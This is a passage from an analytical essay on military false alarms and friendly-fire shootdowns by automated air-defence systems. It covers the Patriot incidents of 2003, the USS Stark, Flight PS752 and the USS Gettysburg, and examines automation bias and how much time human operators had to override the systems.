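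Wright (2015), in *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, wrote that the rocket had led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Joseph Cirincione, an American arms-control expert, wrote in 2013 that he believed military officials had told Yeltsin he had to launch. The Russian accounts that Russia Matters collected do not report such advice, although a 2018 newspaper article says Yeltsin was offered the option of retaliating.

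Sources also differ on what the nuclear forces did. The museum says they went on high alert. A history page by EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, says submarine commanders received orders to prepare for retaliation, but also that reports "differ greatly" on how close Yeltsin came to authorising an attack. Blair believed the strategic forces had received some orders to increase their readiness. He also said Russia had not taken the steps he would have expected if its leaders had been convinced of an attack, such as moving mobile missiles out of their garages or loading warheads onto bombers. James Woolsey, CIA director until January 1995, told Congress in 1996 that there had been "not a full strategic alert" but a greater degree of "strategic inquisitiveness".

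Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at perhaps three out of ten. He thought the alarm had probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin. He argued that Russia does not launch in response to a single missile and, as in his account of 1983, would have waited for explosions on its territory. In the 2025 paper, he writes that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even after one explosion, because they could have taken it for an accident. The most serious step open to Yeltsin and his generals was the preliminary command, and there is no account of them issuing it.

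A weakness in Podvig's argument is that his description of the procedure comes mainly from the Soviet period, and by the mid-1990s Russia had fewer weapons that could survive an attack. Blair and colleagues report that Russia usually kept only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and had dispersed only one or two of its roughly 40 regiments of truck-mounted missiles. They believed the General Staff feared being left with only tens of usable missiles unless it launched on warning. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (2005) argues, however, that such reasoning overestimates how much Russia depends on launching on warning from day to day.

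Blair and colleagues give good reasons why Russian commanders would want to launch quickly, but they do not show that anyone considered launching on 25 January. Even Blair, who said there was "definitely a risk", could not say how large it was and thought the calm political situation had reduced it. He expected that the same rocket would have been far more dangerous during a domestic or international crisis. Russia did have a domestic crisis, the war in Chechnya, but the war gave nobody in Moscow much reason to expect an American attack, so a single unexplained rocket did not fit a larger pattern of threats.

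## 2003: Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft

In the nuclear alarms, officers who doubted a warning had at least a few minutes to check it, and nobody fired. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, soldiers operating the US Army's Patriot air-defence system had about a minute, and sometimes only seconds. They shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar. Military writers call mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

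The official record is incomplete. Britain's Ministry of Defence published a short summary of its inquiry into the first loss. US Central Command, which ran the war, took more than 20 months to release a summary about the second. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, examined all three incidents, but its full report is secret.

### From radar track to launch

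A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at screens. When the radar detects an object, the computer follows its path, which operators call a track, and classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other type. The battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that sends out a coded radio query, which the transponder of a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The operators consider information the computer lacks, such as reports from other units, and apply the rules of engagement, the orders that define when they may fire. Several batteries report to one battalion command post.

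John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Crews can also put the launchers on standby, which blocks any launch until someone returns them to ready.

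| Setting | If the operators do nothing | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic, launchers ready | No launch | Authorise a launch, or abort the interceptor in flight |
| Automatic, launchers ready | The battery fires | Halt the engagement, or abort the interceptor in flight |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | No launch | Return the launchers to ready, after which the battery can fire by itself |

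A slow or confused operator will therefore spare a friendly aircraft in semi-automatic mode but may let the battery destroy it in automatic mode. Against a real missile, the same hesitation is harmless in automatic mode but dangerous in semi-automatic mode.

According to an engineer at the main contractor, the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American missile-defence system of the 1970s designed to shoot at nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is more traffic and a computer is more likely to misidentify something. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode did not suit conventional air defence because its algorithms were "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use that mode.

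In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, and intercepting them involved too many steps in too little time for people to direct each one, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that, despite anecdotal reports of near-fratricides, the Army came home very pleased with Patriot and increasingly trusted its automatic mode. That trust may have been premature even for missiles. The General Accounting Office later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

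### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion began, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The RAF Board of Inquiry had access to the wreckage, the flight recorder and American witnesses. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the board's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no answer, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

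The Board found that the descending Tornado fitted the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile because the description was very broad. Programmers had based it on the many such missiles available around the world. The Board thought they should have used a much tighter definition, based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew's only check was an IFF query, which got no reply. This added little, because Patriot had already taken the lack of a reply into account when it classified the track. The Board concluded that the Tornado's IFF transponder was faulty, most likely because its power supply had failed, and that certain power failures might not trigger a warning in the cockpit. In November 1979, officers knew that the satellites reporting nothing were working, but neither the Patriot crew nor the airmen knew that the transponder had failed.

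Coalition aircraft in Iraq used both the encrypted IFF Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery could query in Mode 4 but had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, which the Board counted as a contributory factor. If the transponder had lost all power, though, it would probably not have answered in Mode 1 either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the Board's list suggests.

The crew also had little outside help because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. A wider view of the airspace would have given them real corroboration, which the IFF query did not, and the Board thought it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

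The Army trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", in the Board's words. It had taught this crew to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms or the particular threats from Iraq. The crew had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had shot down a real Iraqi missile the day before.

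The Board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew would only have needed to wait, but the published summary does not estimate how many more seconds this would have taken. FlightGlobal puts the aircraft 25 kilometres away when the battery destroyed it. An incoming missile flying at three times the speed of sound would cover that distance in about 25 seconds, so if the threat had been real, even a ten-second delay would have used up a large part of the remaining time.

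American investigators emphasised the Tornado's transponder. Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of contributory factors is longer and includes Patriot's classification criteria, its firing doctrine and the crew's training. Each country had some reason to look harder at the other's equipment, but the British summary is more convincing because it also lists the Tornado's transponder, the routing of aircraft and misleading instructions to aircrew.

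The British summary does not name the battery's mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that they chose to fire. Hawley implies that the battery was in automatic mode, since he describes what commanders did afterwards as a way to let the system stay in that mode. If he is right, the minute the crew had was time to stop an automatic launch.

### The F-16

Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the radar for an enemy air-defence site and fired a missile at it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, says that the pilot destroyed the battery, while NBC News says that the missile damaged the radar. Both report that nobody was hurt.

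This was a false alarm in the cockpit. Like the Russian radars in 1995, the pilot's instruments had detected something real, and the error was in identifying it. He might have been more likely to recognise a friendly radar if false alarms by Patriot crews had not made such locks common. Ding writes that pilots feared airspace covered by Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. He quotes one who was relieved by the incident: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more."

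### The Navy F/A-18

On 2 April, two Navy F/A-18C fighters were flying back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk* after a mission over central Iraq. Patriot missiles hit one of them near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Shortly before his death, he had emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries".

Central Command's findings appeared in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The sequence was short:

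1. One Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion command post.
2. The command post also designated the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it.
4. The command post gave the second battery an order, and two interceptors left its launchers.

The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the reports corroborated each other much less than they seemed to, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so a weakness in one was likely to be present in the other.

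The radars may have caused each other's errors. Theodore Postol, a physicist who helped reconstruct the Soviet alarm of 1983, offered an informed guess that when several Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley also thinks the missile was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In his account, the interceptor flew towards where the missile should have been, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18. Central Command's summary says instead that operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, without explaining how. If Postol is right, reports of the same missile from a second or third battery were weak evidence that it existed, and may have been a symptom of the fault.

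#### Who ordered what

The Washington Post wrote that the command post ordered the launch of two missiles, which is probably too strong. According to the summary, as quoted by NBC News, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", two missiles were launched, and soldiers had violated the proper procedures for obtaining launch status. The quoted passage does not mention an order to fire.

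Hawley, whose laboratory reviewed the shootdowns for the Army, explains how the first led to the second. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any engagement, so they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while staying in automatic mode. On 2 April the tactical director at the command post said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a possible engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

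*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11, gives much the same account from unnamed Army sources, in which an officer ordered the launchers up and an automated launch followed. Robert Riggs had travelled with the battalion before and during the invasion but had left the battery before the shootdown. The command post's order is therefore well established, and the evidence for the automatic mode is good, though it does not come from the official summary.

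Readying the launchers in automatic mode in effect gave the system permission to fire. In semi-automatic mode it would have been a reversible step, as starting the bombers' engines was in June 1980. Commanders had added the standby rule to give people more control, and it did stop the computer from firing without a human order. But that order sounded like preparation, so the person giving it could easily miss that it would allow the system to fire.

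The battery's operators had almost no time to correct the mistake. They could have opened a display tab showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources say the interceptors launched before anyone could check. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot saw the launches and tried to evade, and that the missiles reached him in less than ten seconds. That left little time for anyone who had just learned of the launch to abort the engagement. According to Hawley, an Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had enough evidence to abort after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

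#### The battery that waited

About 100 miles to the south, another battery in the battalion was tracking the second F/A-18. Its display first showed the aircraft as an unknown object, then as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say the crew had orders to launch, but they were farther back and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data. The second pilot returned to his ship.

This is the closest the three incidents come to comparing the same decision with and without extra time, but the comparison is imperfect. The sources are unnamed, and the southern crew may have felt safer for reasons other than time. Riggs also reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so nobody can replay what either crew saw. Still, the comparison suggests that operators with enough time to look could find the information they needed to reject the track.

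#### Earlier false tracks

Patriot had displayed false missiles weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers told the television crew that they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon. The company's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not use it to practise recognising them.

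A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks. According to an internal Army briefing, which the Army accidentally posted online, nobody had passed this on to Patriot units in Kuwait, and doing so could have reduced the problem. The Army did not warn pilots either, according to White's father.

Experience made the crews more careful. On 3 April the battery that had shot down White's aircraft showed 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. They were apparently right, since Riggs's sources believe the tracks were friendly aircraft, but they would probably have done the same if one of the tracks had been a real missile.

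### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005) considered Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probably successful. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties.

In *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, pointed out that none of the missiles were Scuds. They were slower types that were easier to hit, and Patriot could not cope with low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly accepted the first point, but replied that the missiles' short range, and the wish to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical warheads, had made them fairly demanding targets.

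Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. This is a base rate, the frequency of real attacks relative to everything that might be mistaken for one, and it largely determines how far an operator can trust a missile symbol on a display. If Patriot had misclassified just one flight in 4,500 as a missile, it would have displayed about nine false missiles, and a missile symbol would have had an even chance of being a friendly aircraft.

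Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but two of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Ding counts three of 12 because he includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire. Because there were 60 batteries and each could observe many flights, the Board estimated that there had been millions of chances for a mistake. With that many chances, even a very unlikely failure would be expected to occur.

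The Board identified three shortcomings. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy and software also did not suit the war, because its procedures were largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach made sense against heavy missile attacks, but not with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

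Based on its findings, the Board recommended that the Pentagon repair Mode 4, improve information sharing, and establish safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also recommended changing Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more oversight and control. The Board did not propose giving up automation, and it expected future wars to be harder, with missiles and aircraft attacking at the same time.

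### Why monitoring degrades judgment

More oversight would help only if people are good at it, and Hawley doubts that they are, at least in the role Patriot gave them. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how soldiers could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that this is unrealistic to ask of anyone.

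His explanation begins with how automation changes the operator's job. In a manual system, the operator takes part in every engagement and so knows what is going on. Automation turns the operator into a supervisor who watches the computer and steps in when it goes wrong. The supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and long uneventful periods make it hard to stay alert.

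People who see that the system is nearly always right stop checking its output against other evidence, a tendency known as automation bias. When something goes wrong, a supervisor notices later than an active operator would, and then has to work out what is happening before deciding what to do. In a one-minute engagement, this can take all the available time.

Over months, operators also lose skills they no longer practise. Simulators help, but it is hard to train for the extreme situations in which a human is most needed. Hawley argues that the Army made this worse after 1991 by giving crews less training and using less experienced soldiers. The Army's own board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Hawley concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its official description.

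In 1992, Hawley wrote the first version of a paper making this argument. He says a warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told him in 2004 that the paper had predicted everything that happened, though he is the only source for this. He also admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors people will make than when or how often they will make them.

Parts of his explanation fit the shootdowns better than others. Boredom probably did not cause either one. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had shot down a missile the day before and had up to 50 tracks to follow, and the battery near Karbala that shot down the F/A-18 was on high alert. Misplaced trust fits the Tornado shootdown well, because the Army had explicitly taught the crew to trust the system. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because commanders had already become cautious enough to put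 the launchers on standby. The main problem in that case was the tactical director's understanding of the mode.

Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because Patriot's identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule it. He blames the way the Army bought the system. Raytheon's software went through design, development and testing in a fixed order, so the soldiers who would use it could not give useful feedback until the design was nearly impossible to change. Operational tests had already shown, for instance, that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in training.

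Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot's development, so the two disagree mainly about how much training could have achieved. One battery held its fire on the second F/A-18, which suggests that operators could sometimes overrule the system successfully. The case also supports Ding, because that crew had more time. Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of time and training better than two shootdowns can.

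### The defence of speed

The best argument for the automatic mode is that a real missile can kill many people if it gets through. In February 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that struck an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than nine times as many people as died in the two shootdowns of 2003. The cause was a software timing error, which had made the radar's tracking inaccurate after many hours of continuous running, and not human hesitation. But the missile would have been just as deadly if it had gotten through because a crew took too long to decide.

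On 20 March, in Patriot's first success of the 2003 war, a battery shot down an Iraqi missile over Kuwait. Commanders credited it with protecting 4,000 soldiers and a hundred helicopters. A soldier in the control station told Riggs that he had at first wondered whether the missile was real. Crews had very little time to settle such doubts, because the missiles flew at up to three times the speed of sound and intelligence officers had warned that Iraq might use chemical warheads.

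Despite his criticism, Hawley thinks some attacks require a high level of automation. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, people who try to approve each step will be overwhelmed, and operators who trust the computer too little can be as dangerous as those who trust it too much.

This is a good defence of automation against ballistic missiles, but a weak one of what happened to the Tornado. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which would have threatened the battery rather than thousands of soldiers or a city. An anti-radiation missile was also a less likely threat. The Defense Science Board's summary lists nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and mentions no real anti-radiation missiles. The risk to the battery's crew was serious, but it did not justify a definition of an anti-radiation missile broad enough to include a jet coming in to land.

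The F/A-18 is a harder case, because the display showed a ballistic missile that would hit the battery within seconds. A crew that waited would have risked their lives on the chance that the system was wrong. Even so, the tactical director tried to get ready while keeping the decision to fire open. The automatic mode removed that option.

Hawley's main objection to Patriot's automatic mode is that it is almost all or nothing, because operators have few chances to influence an engagement once it is on. A person cannot calculate an interception in the time available, but may be able to judge whether the target is plausible while the computer prepares everything else. This check would delay the response to a real missile by a few seconds. Whether the crew can spare them depends on the missile's range and on how many others are coming, so a rule requiring this check that suited the isolated missiles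 of 2003 could fail badly against a large salvo.

### What changed afterwards

The strongest response came immediately after the second shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. They could now engage a target only with specific approval from the controlling Air Force authority. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the order effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot did not fire again during the campaign. The restriction prevented further fratricide, and it caused no missed intercepts only because Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles.

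In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft confirm its IFF with a controlling authority after take-off, since the existing ground check had not revealed the Tornado's fault. He also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, which would have let the Tornado's crew follow the existing procedure for aircraft without a working transponder. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

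The Army added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions, modified its software and displays, and accepted that the system could be wrong. Instructors now teach operators to question the system's classifications and look for evidence against them. Training includes incidents like those of 2003.

Hawley thought these changes were valuable but insufficient. In 2017 he wrote that the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements, but that the Army had not substantially lengthened its training and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews testing new Patriot software continued to make errors like those of 2003, especially when a test departed from its script and presented something they had never seen.

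## Three air-defence cases for comparison: USS Stark, Flight PS752 and USS Gettysburg

Waiting spared a friendly fighter from one Patriot battery in 2003, but it has not always helped air-defence crews. In 1987, sailors on the American frigate USS Stark watched an Iraqi aircraft approach for several minutes without firing, and its missiles killed 37 of the crew. In 2020, an Iranian missile operator shot down the airliner flying as PS752 without waiting for the permission his instructions required. In 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters although, according to the Navy's investigators, people on duty had enough time to prevent it.

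### USS Stark, 17 May 1987

Iran and Iraq were at war, and Iraqi aircraft often flew down the Persian Gulf to attack ships. The frigate *Stark* was patrolling international waters outside both countries' declared war zones. At 8 p.m., more than an hour before the attack, an American radar aircraft alerted the ship to an approaching Iraqi Mirage fighter, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. The Mirage could carry the Exocet, an anti-ship missile with a nominal range of 38 nautical miles.

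Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the Navy's formal investigation and reconstructed the last 15 minutes from testimony and recorded radio traffic. The U.S. Navy (2018) has published his findings of fact with his opinions blacked out. The Naval Institute considers his work more authoritative than a parallel inquiry by a congressional committee, because Sharp's team cross-examined everyone involved and the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors.

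| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:55 | The captain asks why the ship's radar has not found the aircraft, and an operator changes the radar's range setting |
| 20:57 | The captain goes to his cabin |
| 21:01 | The radar picks up the Mirage |
| 21:02 | An operator predicts that it will pass within 4 nautical miles |
| 21:03 | With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, the operator asks to send the standard warning; the officer in charge answers "No, wait" |
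| 21:05 | The Mirage turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first Exocet; the officer in charge notices the turn, orders a warning and has someone call the captain |
| 21:08 | The pilot fires the second Exocet; the ship sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

In one finding, Sharp gives 20:58 as the time of the first radar contact. Counting from 21:01, the crew had six minutes before the Mirage fired and eight before the first missile hit. The aircraft's reported distances imply that it came within Exocet range at about 21:04, so its pilot could have fired earlier.

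USS Stark's equipment had given the crew accurate information. At 21:04 they told the regional commander that they were tracking an Iraqi Mirage, so they only had to judge what its pilot intended. The tactical action officer, who ran the ship's defence in the captain's absence, expected the aircraft to fly past harmlessly. His team prepared to collect data for the required report on the encounter.

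He had some reason to think so. Iraqi aircraft had flown the same kind of attack run on 13 and 14 May and twice that morning, without harming an American ship. In February, staff officers had told the *Stark*'s crew that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely, but that indiscriminate attacks were a significant danger. The day before, the captain had attended another briefing on the Iraqi flights, and at 20:15 he had told the tactical action officer to keep a close eye on this aircraft.

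#### Delay, or time left unused

The rules of engagement gave the crew options between doing nothing and shooting the Mirage down. Ships were to ask an unidentified aircraft for its identity and intentions, repeat the question, warn it if it kept coming, and then take further steps. Commanders were told not to "stop after just one step" and that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack.

The crew left undone, or did too late, a series of things that they could have reversed if the aircraft had flown past:

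- They did not warn the pilot until he had fired.
- Nobody told the captain that the radar had found the Mirage.
- The weapons console stood vacant. When the tactical action officer finally sent someone to operate it, the ship's second-in-command was sitting there and had to move. He had come in on administrative business and had not asked what was going on.
- The technician for the fire-control radar and the close-in gun, an automatic weapon for shooting down missiles at the last moment, had gone to the toilet at 20:50 and had not returned.
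- The gun stayed in standby.
- A sailor went up to arm the launchers for chaff, which decoys missiles, only at 21:08. It took him about 45 seconds.
- The ship never turned to give its weapons a clear field of fire.

The crew could have taken all of these steps between 21:01 and 21:07 without believing that an attack was under way and without opening fire. Once the first Exocet was in the air, nobody needed to guess the pilot's intentions, and a prepared crew would have had about two minutes to use chaff and the gun. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at 21:07, but at first he took it for something on the surface.

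It is hardest to judge whether preparation would have saved the ship. Sharp concluded that the combat system, if used properly, could have defended the *Stark* before the first hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. That conclusion assumes the equipment was working at its best, but the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests because of a badly connected wire. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, and some of them wrongly believed that they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas.

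A radio warning might have been more useful to the *Stark* than any weapon. Iraq later claimed that the ship had been inside the war zone declared by Iran, but it was 20 nautical miles outside. If the pilot also believed it was inside, the standard warning would have corrected him, because it identified the ship as a US Navy warship in international waters. Nobody can know whether he would have listened, but the tactical action officer, who postponed the warning at 21:03, would have lost nothing by sending it if the aircraft was harmless.

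Shooting down the Mirage at 21:04 would have been much harder to justify. Several earlier flights had produced the same information and harmed no American ship, and a captain who fired on that basis would eventually have destroyed an aircraft that posed no threat. *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark* (Crane, 2019) records that the attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21. Sharp's investigators accused the captain of "laxness", and the Navy let him and his weapons officer resign without courts-martial. The *Stark*'s crew could reasonably hold fire as long as they used the time to get ready, but they had hardly begun when the first missile was already on its way.

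### Flight PS752, 8 January 2020

Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, a Boeing 737, was climbing out of Tehran on its way to Kyiv when two Iranian missiles struck it. All 176 people on board died. Iran first denied shooting the plane down, then admitted that one of its air-defence units had mistaken the airliner for an American missile.

Iran's air defences had gone to a higher state of alert at about 4 a.m., as tension with the United States rose after the killing of General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. The alert also meant that the military had to approve each airliner's departure, and it approved PS752 at 6:10, World of Aviation reported. Somebody in the Iranian military therefore knew about the flight before takeoff.

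#### How an airliner came to look like a missile

The unit that fired was an SA-15, a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radar and short-range missiles. Its radar measures a target's direction relative to the vehicle, so the crew must align the system with north after each move to get correct compass bearings. This crew had recently moved and got the alignment wrong. Iran's civil aviation authority put the error at 107 degrees in a factual report of July 2020, according to DW, and Iran's final report put it at 105.

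The whole picture on the operator's screen was rotated by 105 degrees. Tehran's main airport lay south-east of the launcher, at a bearing of very roughly 135 degrees, so it would have appeared at about 240 degrees, a little west of south-west. An airliner that had just taken off from there would seem to be arriving from the direction of Iraq.

In Iran's account, the operator classified the target as a threat and tried to report it to a coordination centre, but his message did not get through. According to the July report, quoted in OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752*, he fired at 02:44:41 GMT (6:14:41 in Tehran) "without receiving any response from the Coordination Centre". The aircraft had done nothing unusual, and its transponder was broadcasting normally.

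#### The ten seconds

Three days after the shootdown, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said the operator had ten seconds to decide. He attributed the mistake to this and to the broken communications.

Even if the ten-second figure is right, Iranian procedure required the operator to get approval before firing and to hold fire if he could not reach the centre. Iran's investigators treated the launch as a breach of the rules, and AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) gives the same reading. The rule was sensible because the centre was the operator's best source of corroboration. The military had approved the flight less than five minutes earlier, and with a working connection the centre might have told him so in one sentence.

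The ten seconds also came at the end of a much longer period in which people could have found the error. Canada, which lost dozens of citizens on the flight, appointed a Forensic Team to examine Iran's explanation. The team's *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* reports that the SA-15 had been deployed, and was probably operating, for six hours. The team thinks the operator likely misaligned the system and failed to notice in that time.

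#### What Canada disputes

The Canadian investigators consider the misalignment an incomplete explanation, though they do not reject it. Their main complaint is that Iran blamed one operator for a failure of command.

An SA-15 does not normally work alone. Its immediate commanders should have been comparing its tracks with those of other units, and the Forensic Team argues that an error of 105 degrees should have been obvious to them. Other flights had left the same airport that morning, and the team believes the crew very likely spoke to their commanders several times to identify them. If the radar was already misaligned, those airliners would also have appeared in the wrong place, yet the crew did not fire on them. Iran has not adequately explained why the crew treated PS752 differently.

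Iran also left a gap at the most important point in the chain. A centre that coordinated civil and military traffic had radar data and flight information for PS752. In the chapter *Command and Control Failures*, the Canadian team points out that Iran gave no evidence on whether anyone passed this information to the missile unit or its commanders. Iran also did not say where the operator's coordination centre was or what position it held in the Revolutionary Guards' air defences.

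Canada was an injured party and relied largely on what Iran chose to disclose, so it could not establish what happened inside the chain of command. But its objections are mostly that information is missing, which is true whichever side one believes. In 2023 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice, alleging among other things that it had failed to investigate the shootdown properly.

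Obeying the rule would have spared Flight PS752, but it might also have let a real cruise missile through to Tehran. Whoever wrote the rule apparently accepted that risk, which seems right for a launcher stationed near a busy international airport. Iran could have reduced both risks, without shortening operators' decision time, by grounding civil flights while its launchers were on alert. An unidentified track would then have been much less likely to be an airliner.

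PS752 shows that a rule requiring an operator to wait for approval is weak protection when he can launch a missile without it.

### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* and the ships around it. The group had been in the Red Sea for little more than a week. The Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to attack US Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, so a missile symbol on a screen was far more believable there than in Iraq in 2003.

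That evening the carrier's aircraft bombed Houthi targets. The Houthis retaliated sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Some hours later, as the aircraft were returning to land on the carrier, the *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two F/A-18F fighters. The first missile destroyed its target after the two crew members had ejected. The second missed. The ship had also tracked a third American fighter as a target but did not fire at it.

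The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page report in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) is the official summary, and journalists who read the report have quoted much more of it.

#### What the ship's screens showed

The sailors in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew directs combat, had poor information about nearby aircraft. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the causes. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks. Some radio calls went unacknowledged as the fighters returned. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two more appeared, the system labelled them "unknown" and the crew came to believe they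 were cruise missiles.

IFF should have corrected this, but it too had been failing on and off throughout the voyage. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know it was not working. As with the British Tornado in 2003, they could not tell that the lack of a friendly reply meant very little. Because its helicopter was landing, the cruiser had also reduced its main radar's coverage until shortly before the launches, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems with its own radar.

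The captain, Justin Hodges, decided to fire. The published record does not make clear how long he had to decide. The investigators called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", judging it against all the information available to him, including what his team knew but did not manage to tell him. That is a demanding standard, and they acknowledged that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. They concluded that he had little grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it.

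#### Why nobody stopped him

Warships have many people watching the same picture partly so that someone will object to a mistake. The US Navy calls this "forceful backup". Investigators found that people across the group of ships had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident" but did not provide that backup, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

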